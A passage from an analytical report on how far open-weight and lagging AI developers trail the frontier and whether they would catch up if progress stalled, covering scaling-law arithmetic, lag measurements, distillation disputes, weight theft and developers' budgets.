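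| Years after GPT-4 | Task length, leader | Task length, meek developer | Success on a one-hour task, leader | Success on a one-hour task, meek developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 3.5 | 6 hours | 1 hour | 83% | 49% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | almost 100% | 97% |

Between year five and year ten, the gap between the two developers shrinks from 26 points to about 3 in success rate, but grows from 35 hours to some 14,000 in task length. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who would disagree about whether the developers are converging. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants each short piece to be right, so will soon find the cheap model good enough. The other wants to hand over the longest project possible and will keep paying for the best model.

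These are illustrations, not forecasts. The seven-month doubling time is an older figure, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A leader that can always handle tasks three times as long as a follower can may have a large advantage at one point on the scale and almost none at another.

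### What a freeze in spending would do

Neither paper works through the case that matters most for a stall, where spending freezes with the leader's budget at a fixed multiple of the follower's. The calculations here apply the papers' formulas to that case. Suppose that when spending freezes, the leader can train with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and the follower with 10<sup>26</sup>, and that effective compute then grows 3.92-fold a year for both.

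| Measure | At the freeze | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in loss | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Success on a one-hour task | 88% against 73% | 99% against 98% |
| Task length | 10 hours against 3.3 | 280 hours against 91 |
| Ratio of effective compute | 10 | 10 |
| Lag | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

The ten-hour starting point is invented, and the task figures are based on the assumption that all the growth in Fogelson and colleagues' trend comes from effective compute.

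The follower lags the leader by ln *k* / ln *r*, where *k* is the leader's budget divided by the follower's. In a freeze neither *k* nor *r* changes, so the lag is 1.7 years at every level of capability. The gap in loss shrinks even though the lag stays the same, because each further year of progress reduces the loss by less.

Even the small gap is detectable in a short text. *Meek Models* includes a formula for how much text an ideal observer needs to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The result is about 90 tokens at the freeze and about 255, or a long paragraph, five years later.

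A freeze helps the follower in one respect. Both developers' compute now grows at the same rate, so the gap closes on any measure that grows more slowly than log *C*. That condition is much easier to meet than growing more slowly than log log *C*. The number of nines grows exactly as fast as log *C*, so that gap stays constant and the follower keeps making about 43% more errors than the leader. If the leader's spending had kept growing 3.57-fold a year, the lag would have grown by about 11 months for each further year of frontier progress.

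The lag also depends on *r*. If progress slows for everyone, the follower falls further behind in years. With a tenfold difference in budget, the lag is 3.4 years if progress is 1.95-fold a year, the rate estimated for small training runs, and 5.8 years if it is 1.49-fold, the rate from hardware gains alone.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives reason to expect such a slowdown. In its model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so algorithmic progress depends on the growth of experimental compute. Compute and the length of tasks AI can complete have both grown at steady rates since 2019, which in this model means that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. In a freeze, compute would grow only as fast as hardware improves. By this rule, a drop from fivefold to 1.4-fold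 a year would stretch the doubling time for task length from seven months to nearly three years, and the lag for a tenfold difference in budget would be a little over four years.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not in method. In both families, task length rose roughly as a power law with compute, though it levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. They regard this as limited support. Their model also does not allow for AI systems that speed up research without extra compute, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is already happening.

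None of these cases is a full stall, since the leader's task length still grows 28-fold in five years at the higher rate. If performance has hit a true ceiling, the lag given by the same formula is temporary, and the gap is zero on every measure once the follower reaches the ceiling. At 3.92-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget gets there 1.7 years after the leader, and one with a thousandth gets there after 5.1 years.

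But if algorithms also stop getting more efficient and only hardware improves, the follower with a thousandth of the budget waits 17 years. Full convergence therefore requires research that keeps lowering the cost of existing capabilities without finding ways to exceed them. That is possible, because the limit might be data rather than methods, but it is a narrow condition.

### Dangers that begin at a fixed level

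For some dangers, it hardly matters whether followers catch up. Fogelson and colleagues point out that much of the harm from a capability may come once a model passes a fixed threshold. Their examples include reliably reproducing a software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. A model that explains those steps well enough is dangerous even if another model explains them better.

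If a leader crosses such a threshold today, a follower with a hundredth of its budget crosses it 3.4 years later if training efficiency improves 3.92-fold a year, or 6.9 years later if it improves 1.95-fold, even if the leader is far ahead by then. Restricting a rival's chips delays its crossing but doesn't prevent it.

Jayson Lynch, a co-author of both papers, told MIT Sloan that soon "lots of people will have access to really strong models", and that the largest models would not stay much more powerful for long. The theorems in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* support the first claim more firmly than the second, because access to any given level of capability spreads as costs fall, but the largest models can stay ahead indefinitely on measures with no upper limit.

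Existing dangers can therefore spread without a stall, but a stall would reduce the defenders' advantage when they do. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the largest investors, who then have some time to prepare. A leader could, for example, use its newer model to find and repair software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. If the frontier has kept moving for 3.4 years, the defenders have a much better model than the attackers. If it has stalled at a ceiling, both sides have the same model, and the defenders' remaining advantages are their head start and the money to run more copies. Even a better model may not help much in biology, where Pilz and colleagues think attack may be far easier than defence.

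A stall also limits what can spread this way. Followers gain every dangerous capability the leaders already have, but nobody gains more dangerous ones until progress resumes.

Some harms have no natural threshold, so the leader's advantage continues to matter for them. An attacker can keep hitting more targets and attacking faster, and success against an active defender depends on how good the defender is.

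### Secret methods, contests and new kinds of data

Both papers assume that everyone gets the same algorithmic improvements. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times more efficient with compute than others. At a rate of 3.92-fold a year, a permanent advantage of that size would add three years to the lag. Three years is probably too high for the frontier, where differences in compute explained most of the results.

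Followers do worse if leaders keep accumulating secrets than if the leaders' advantage is fixed. If a follower received only half of the algorithmic gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, the tenfold difference in effective compute would grow to about 130-fold after five years of frozen spending. Fogelson and colleagues reply that leaders and followers still converge on bounded measures in the long run, as long as some progress reaches everyone. But convergence may take much longer than a stall, which lasts only some years.

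Methods that work better at scale also favor developers with more compute, even if every method is published immediately. The estimates of Gundlach and colleagues for 2012 to 2023 imply that each tenfold increase in compute raised the gain from new algorithms about 2.3-fold. A comparable series of inventions during a freeze would turn a tenfold difference in compute budget into a 23-fold difference in effective compute.

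A follower may also hit a lower ceiling than the leader. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, the share of problems solved followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off:

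*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>).

Here *R*<sub>0</sub> is the score before this training, *A* is the ceiling, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Many popular techniques changed only how fast the score rose, but a few changed the ceiling. For instance, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

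This is a serious problem for the theorem about bounded measures, which assumes that everyone follows the same curve. A follower that didn't know about the numerical fix would level off at 0.52, and more compute would not help. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that look better in small runs do worse in large ones, so a developer with little compute might settle on the wrong recipe. But a detail like numerical precision is easy to copy once somebody publishes it, as Khatri and colleagues did.

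In contests, only relative strength counts. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Ten times the compute gave an advantage of 500 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 95% of the time. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similarly regular gains from compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

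If this carried over to a freeze, the follower would keep losing 95% of its contests with the leader however much both improved. The advantage in Hex disappears only when both sides approach perfect play, and trading, litigation and cyberwarfare have no known equivalent of perfect play. An advantage can disappear sooner against a fixed opponent. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so the strongest chess program no longer has an advantage for that purpose. Pilz and colleagues add that where rivals compete directly, even a tiny lead in performance can bring most of the rewards, and an early leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical lead.

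The last assumption is that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues attribute convergence to all models approaching this same target, with larger models picking up ever rarer skills from it. A system that practises on problems and learns from its own attempts has no such fixed target. The floor of 1.7 in the scaling law limits how well any model can predict human writing, but not how good a system can become at proving theorems or writing software. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model applies to such training. If it doesn't, leaders' models could keep learning new things after text has run out.

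## How far behind are followers now, and how do they keep up?

The best open-weight models are roughly three to eight months behind the best publicly available closed models, even though their developers have perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute. Much of their ability to keep up depends on having someone stronger to copy, which matters for what would happen in a stall.

### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take the best open-weight model on a given day and look back to when closed models were last at that level. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the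 difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The "not significantly better" test is generous to open models. Epoch AI refits its index to random resamples of the benchmark results and counts an open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises to six months.

Other groups apply the same idea to different tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, included private benchmarks in its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu AI (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) focuses on hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months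 behind on cyber*, which uses a special version of Epoch AI's index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on task length. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. The newest general figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index from Artificial Analysis.

| Measured by | Date | What was compared | Lag in months |
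|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
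| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

### Why the figures disagree

Timing explains some of the spread in lag estimates. A lag grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Raschka calculated that it was 93 days behind by 3 December. An average over many days includes this waiting time, but a release-day figure does not.

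The type of test makes a bigger difference. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain its lower estimate.

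GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, where the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

Developers can train on problems that resemble public benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones. Top models also score near the maximum on many public tests, so their scores can be close even when their abilities differ. For general ability, six to eight months is therefore a better estimate of the lag than three or four, at least for the models CAISI tested. Nobody has yet published a comparable private test of Kimi K3.1 Pro's general ability, so the three-month estimate for that model may be too low.

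The institutes' own hacking tests give fairly consistent results. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best models released four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks against a company network it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI has fewer of these simulations and gives them less weight. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind, so the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2026. It has roughly held since then, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares a closed model from June with an open-weight model from November.

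A model that is a few months behind the frontier can still be much less capable. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, shortly before its weights came out in July. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test on 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. Two closed models had made unusually large advances that spring, and a follower a few months behind such an advance may have none of the new ability.

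Advanced cyber capabilities took about five months to spread to an open-weight model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and restricted it to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated attacks by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that by September Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's estimate of six to seven months is similar.

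### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and compare models within each era on benchmarks from that time. The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and an open model took 8.5 months to match it. In the present era of agents, open models took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and six to pass GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves in each era. However, this trend is based on only three points, and the last changes by more than a month depending on which closed model counts as the first of its era.

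Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows how fragile such trends are. In June, extending a straight line through the lags on one popular index gave a lag of zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not trust this projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of three months on a related index.

Epoch AI's two general estimates of the lag are also only weak evidence that it is widening. The October 2025 estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the later estimate of four months falls within that interval. In 2024, the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini. The lag has repeatedly grown when a leader found something new and shrunk as others copied it.

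### The hidden frontier

All these measurements compare released models, but the frontier also includes models that their developers keep to themselves. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which was 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5. Followers also need time between finishing a model and publishing it, so

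true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, matched Fable 5's score 175 days after Fable 5 came out. If Anthropic already had that capability in mid-February, the true lag was up to 289 days. Any delay between Amazon finishing Ergo and releasing it would reduce this figure.

Leading companies may be waiting longer to release their models. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, followers would appear to catch up on public benchmarks because releases had stalled, even as the leaders' internal models kept improving.

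### A tenth of the compute

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The imbalance between countries is similar. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

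Ho tentatively guesses that the gap in total compute has not changed much over time, which would explain why the lag has been fairly steady. He doesn't expect the gap to narrow much in the next two to three years. American companies are building enormous data centres, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold Chinese developers back. Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Z.ai has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

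If everyone's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the leader's rate in *Meek Models*, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should be ln 10 / ln 14 = 0.87 years behind, or ten and a half months. Measured lags are mostly shorter, between three and eight months. If the true lags are longer than the measured ones, that would explain some of the difference. The rest would have to come from followers using compute more efficiently than the leaders did.

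One pair of models gives a rough idea of how much copying helps. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, though it calls the second figure speculative. CAISI found the two models similar. On these estimates, DeepSeek needed about a seventh of the compute, eight and a half months later. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, they account for a twofold saving and leave a factor of about 3.3 unexplained. At Ho's guess of tenfold a year, they account for a fivefold saving and leave a factor of only 1.3. The help from copying could therefore be substantial or quite small, and one pair of models is not enough to determine which.

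### Published methods and moving staff

Once a leader has shown that something works, others can often rebuild it from a few clues. One academic team knew only the broad outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months, the team had built a version that scored about 80% on a standard measure, against 90% for the original. Within months of OpenAI announcing o1, several developers produced their own reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 may have taken a tenth of o1's training compute, although the estimate for o1 is little more than a guess.

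Copying a method still takes time and money. Epoch AI notes that even a follower who understood a new method immediately would need to train a model with it, which might take three months. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't learn everything they need from other people's results. Leaders also read what followers publish, and Ho doubts that copied methods favour followers enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

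People carry methods with them when they change jobs, and some researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller developers such as France's Mistral AI. But higher pay draws researchers to the leading labs, with a junior researcher earning about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job changes probably spread particular secrets quickly, but there is no good reason to think they favour followers overall.

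### Distillation and the disputes of 2026

Distillation favours followers, because a leader has no stronger public model to learn from. DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1, training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. The largest scored 94% on a mathematics test, where R1 scored 97%, and 62% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 72%. The smallest scored only 34% on the science questions.

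On some individual benchmarks, distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI suggests the saving is several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. For example, Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other techniques, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the areas their training emphasised, which may partly explain the gap between public and private test results. Distillation rarely replaces reinforcement learning, so followers usually still have to do their own.

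Several leading American developers prohibit this use of their models. In one of a series of accusations in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and alleged that MiniMax's share was at least 10 million exchanges. If each exchange averaged roughly 10,000 tokens, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

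In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). GPT-5.5 had been public for less than eight weeks when GLM-5.2 appeared, which left time for some extra post-training but little else. If Z.ai did copy the two models, GLM-5.2 still lacks much of their ability. It solved 39% of CAISI's hacking challenges, compared with 48% for Opus 4.8 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

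Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, made a similar charge against Moonshot, accusing it of distilling Anthropic's technology. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the accusation and argues that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support it. The results fit the charge, since a distilled model copies best what its teacher demonstrates most often. But a company with less compute, or less interest in hacking, would get the same results without distilling another company's model.

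Resemblance between models is also poor evidence. Analysts who compare the words that models overuse have concluded that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's. Ho is unsure how much weight this deserves, and mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models had learned from DeepSeek's. None of these disputes has produced a reliable estimate of how much of a follower's progress comes from distillation.

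### Released weights and theft

A follower can also start from someone else's published model and pay only for the additional training, as DeepSeek did with Qwen. The clearest evidence of how much this training can add comes from Z.ai's own models. In its release notes for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. Within about two months of GLM-5.2's release, this post-training had more than doubled the model's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. Anyone could have downloaded GLM-5.2 and tried the same thing, although they would have needed Z.ai's training problems and enough compute to use them.

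Released weights also spread frontier capability to people who don't train models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

Theft is the hardest route to assess because a successful thief has reason to keep quiet. A copy of a stolen frontier model would perform as well as the original on private tests. Published open-weight models do noticeably worse on those tests, so they are probably not copies. This doesn't rule out a government secretly running a stolen model, or the theft of training methods, which would look much like independent discovery.

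### What a stall does to each route

Distillation would work better in a stall. At present, by the time a follower has collected a frontier model's answers and trained on them, that model is out of date. If the frontier stopped, the follower could keep collecting answers, find out where its own model was still weaker, and train again. But the answers contain only what the frontier model can already do, so a follower can catch up by copying but has to make its own discoveries to get ahead. Ho makes the same distinction, and adds that a follower who has caught up by copying is in a better position to make the next advance.

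All this assumes that the best model is available to customers. If the leader stopped selling access, or sold it only to selected customers, followers would have to copy the best public model instead. They could then match that model and still be well behind the leader.

Secret methods would gradually lose their value in a stall. Leaders now replace old secrets with new ones, but they would find few new ones that raised capability, and the old ones would have years to leak. Whether staff took those methods to followers would depend on what caused the stall. After a funding collapse, leaders would lay off people who knew their methods, but followers might have no money to hire them. If budgets survived and more compute simply stopped improving models, leaders could keep paying people to stay.

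Stolen weights would stay valuable for longer in a stall. A thief who takes a frontier model today gets a lead of several months over the best open-weight models. If the frontier stalls, the stolen model stays among the best for as long as the stall lasts, so a slow, expensive theft becomes more worthwhile. Published weights would also stay valuable. If a developer at the old frontier were still willing to publish, a single release would give the best available model to everyone who could run it.

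### From a lag to a date

A six-month lag behind a moving frontier means that a follower would reach a stationary one in six months only if it kept moving as fast as the frontier had. Suppose the frontier's effective compute grew by a factor *g* each year until it stopped. A follower with a lag of *L* then has to make up a factor of *g*<sup>*L*</sup>. If its own effective compute grows by a factor *q* a year after the stop, the time to parity is

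*T* = *L* × ln *g* / ln *q*.

With *g* at 14, as before, the formula gives these results:

| What the follower still has after the stop | *q* | Time to parity from a 4-month lag | Time to parity from an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing budget, better chips and algorithms | 14 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Flat budget, better chips and algorithms | 3.92 | 8 months | 15 months |
| Flat budget, better chips only | 1.4 | 2.6 years | 5.2 years |

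Followers with the same measured lag could therefore take anywhere from a few months to several years to catch up. The first row fits a stall in which more compute stops improving frontier models but investors keep funding followers. A funding collapse would be closer to the last row, or worse, because budgets would shrink. Distillation from a teacher model that has stopped improving could shorten any of these times, but the formula does not include it.

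Mozilla's figures give an even shorter time. The best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can, and the length open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months. At that pace, open models would catch up in about three months if the frontier stopped advancing. But they have improved this fast partly because their developers copied models that were also improving, so the pace would probably not last through a long stall.

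Unreleased models make the starting lag longer than it appears, and private tests suggest that followers would match the frontier on an index before matching it in ability. These measurements also track only the best open-weight model at any time, so they can't show how many developers would catch up together. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, but in December 2026 Amazon's best open-weight model was about three months further behind than Moonshot's.

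## Who could reach a stalled frontier, and what would keep others out?

One follower being a few months behind the leaders doesn't show that many others are close behind it. How many are close depends on whether we mean training a frontier model, running one, or running millions of copies, because these have very different costs.

A small company could afford to run Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), and the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the newsletter Interconnected. ZURB's *Kimi K3 Broke the Rule That Open Meant Cheap* notes that this won't fit in the memory of a standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, or even eight of the newer B200s. Two H200 servers would be enough. Renting them at an assumed $3 per chip per hour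 would cost about $420,000 a year, and they could serve many users at once.

Running a million copies is far more expensive. K3 writes about 33 tokens a second, and Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens it writes. At that price, a copy writing nonstop would cost about $16,000 a year, and a million copies would cost $16 billion a year, plus a charge for everything they read. An actor can therefore own a frontier model but be unable to afford to run a million copies of it.

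### Candidates by budget

Companies with large profits from other businesses would probably be the first to reach a stalled frontier, because they can afford to fail and try again. Meta is an example. In the spring of 2026, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) listed only five companies able to spend the billions of dollars that a leading model then required: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Second Thoughts judged that the last three were getting poor results for their money, and saw no obvious reason to think that Meta would ever produce a leading general-purpose model. By October, just over a year after Meta overhauled its AI work, Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, placed its new closed models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks, and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google.

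Mid-sized developers have less money but can still raise billions. *The Warring States Period*, an investor's essay from mid-2026, counts ten large developers worldwide, including the five American companies, four in China, and Mistral in France. DeepSeek had just raised over $7 billion, Z.ai $4 billion and Moonshot $2 billion. The investor had expected training costs to concentrate the industry, and admits to underestimating investors' willingness to fund challengers. Most of these smaller companies publish their models' weights, as does Reflection AI, an American start-up backed by Nvidia.

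States are a newer kind of entrant. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes a contest that South Korea's government launched in 2025 to develop a national model. Fifteen groups applied and five got in. The government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 chips for three of them for the first round, and budgeted about $350 million for the whole contest. The aim was to reach 95% of frontier performance. In August 2026 the leading closed models scored 61 to 63 on Artificial Analysis's index, so meeting the target would have required more than 57. The best Korean model scored 47. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that the science ministry was considering concentrating its money on a single developer.

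Two months later the government announced a much larger programme. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the public share will be 4.7 trillion won, including 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and that participating companies must match it. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the programme is expected to begin in March 2027, while the older contest continues. Even this is modest by the standards of the leading AI companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, rents 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, so Korea's public money would cover this rental for less than four months.

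A university in Abu Dhabi has got quite far with less compute. Its model, described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), uses 23.6 billion of its 375 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens before post-training. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, that is 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a twenty-seventh of Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. Compared with four other open-weight models from about the same time, it ranked first or second on most tests of coding and agentic work but was weaker on expert-level science. Mozilla reports that Switzerland also has a national model, which a public consortium trained on public supercomputers.

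The most surprising entrant is Motif Technologies, a Korean start-up with fewer than 30 people and $17 million in funding. It trained the 314-billion-parameter Motif 3 on 768 B200 chips. Kan and colleagues estimate that compute, including experiments, cost about $15 million, and call Motif 3 the best open model outside China at the time. Its score of 47 was still well short of the frontier. It also came last with the contest's expert reviewers and test users, and the government eliminated it. Its benchmark scores may have exaggerated its ability, although the user tests were not blind and may have favoured better-known companies.

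Small groups could also pool their hardware. In decentralised training, computers at distant sites each train a copy of the model for many steps before exchanging a compressed summary of the changes, so an ordinary internet connection is fast enough. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used this method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with up to 112 H100 chips on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the GPT-5 estimate. Larger runs have followed. Pooling removes the need for one big data centre, but groups would still need to obtain enough chips.

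The table shows how many years after the frontier stops each of these budgets could pay for a model that originally cost $1 billion to train. It uses two of the earlier rates of falling cost.

| Budget | Example | Years if costs fall 3.92-fold a year | Years if costs fall 1.95-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion or more | Moonshot's 2026 funding, Korea's new programme | 0 | 0 |
| $350 million | Korea's first contest | 0.8 | 1.6 |
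| $15 million | Motif | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| $1 million | A university department | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| $10,000 | An individual | 8.4 | 17.2 |

These are the earliest possible dates because they assume that the whole budget goes on one successful run, while real developers spend much of their compute on experiments. Still, money alone would let perhaps a dozen companies and a few states try to match the old frontier almost at once, and groups like Motif within several years. Individuals would have to wait for someone to publish the weights of a frontier model.

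### Chips and the servers that connect them

A developer needs enough chips and fast connections between them. A large model is spread over many chips, which have to exchange results constantly while it runs. Links between chips in the same server are very fast, but connections between servers are much slower. Older Nvidia servers link eight chips, while newer Nvidia racks link 72 and can train and run very large models much more efficiently. American export controls keep the best of this equipment from Chinese developers.

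This has not stopped Chinese developers from building very large models. Moonshot's K3 is too big for an eight-chip server, and Alibaba's latest model has 2.4 trillion parameters. Poorly connected chips seem to make such models slower and more expensive, but not impossible. This barrier would shrink over time if the frontier stopped at a size like K3's, but older servers would be much less useful if it stopped at a model ten times larger.

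Money can't always solve a country's chip shortage either. Kan and colleagues note that Korea can finance land, power and buildings but has no domestic rival to Nvidia's chips. Old chips don't always get cheaper with age. Second Thoughts reports that rents for four-year-old H100s had begun to soar, after falling for some time, because demand exceeded supply. A stall could bring rents back down if demand fell. *The Warring States Period* warns that at the present scale of investment, any slowdown in revenue could leave hundreds of billions of dollars of capacity stranded. That would be a good time for a follower that still had cash to buy.

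### Serving the model

Even a developer that catches up with the frontier may be unable to meet demand. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. In Second Thoughts' view, China as a whole has too few data centres to support the intensity of use now common in the United States.

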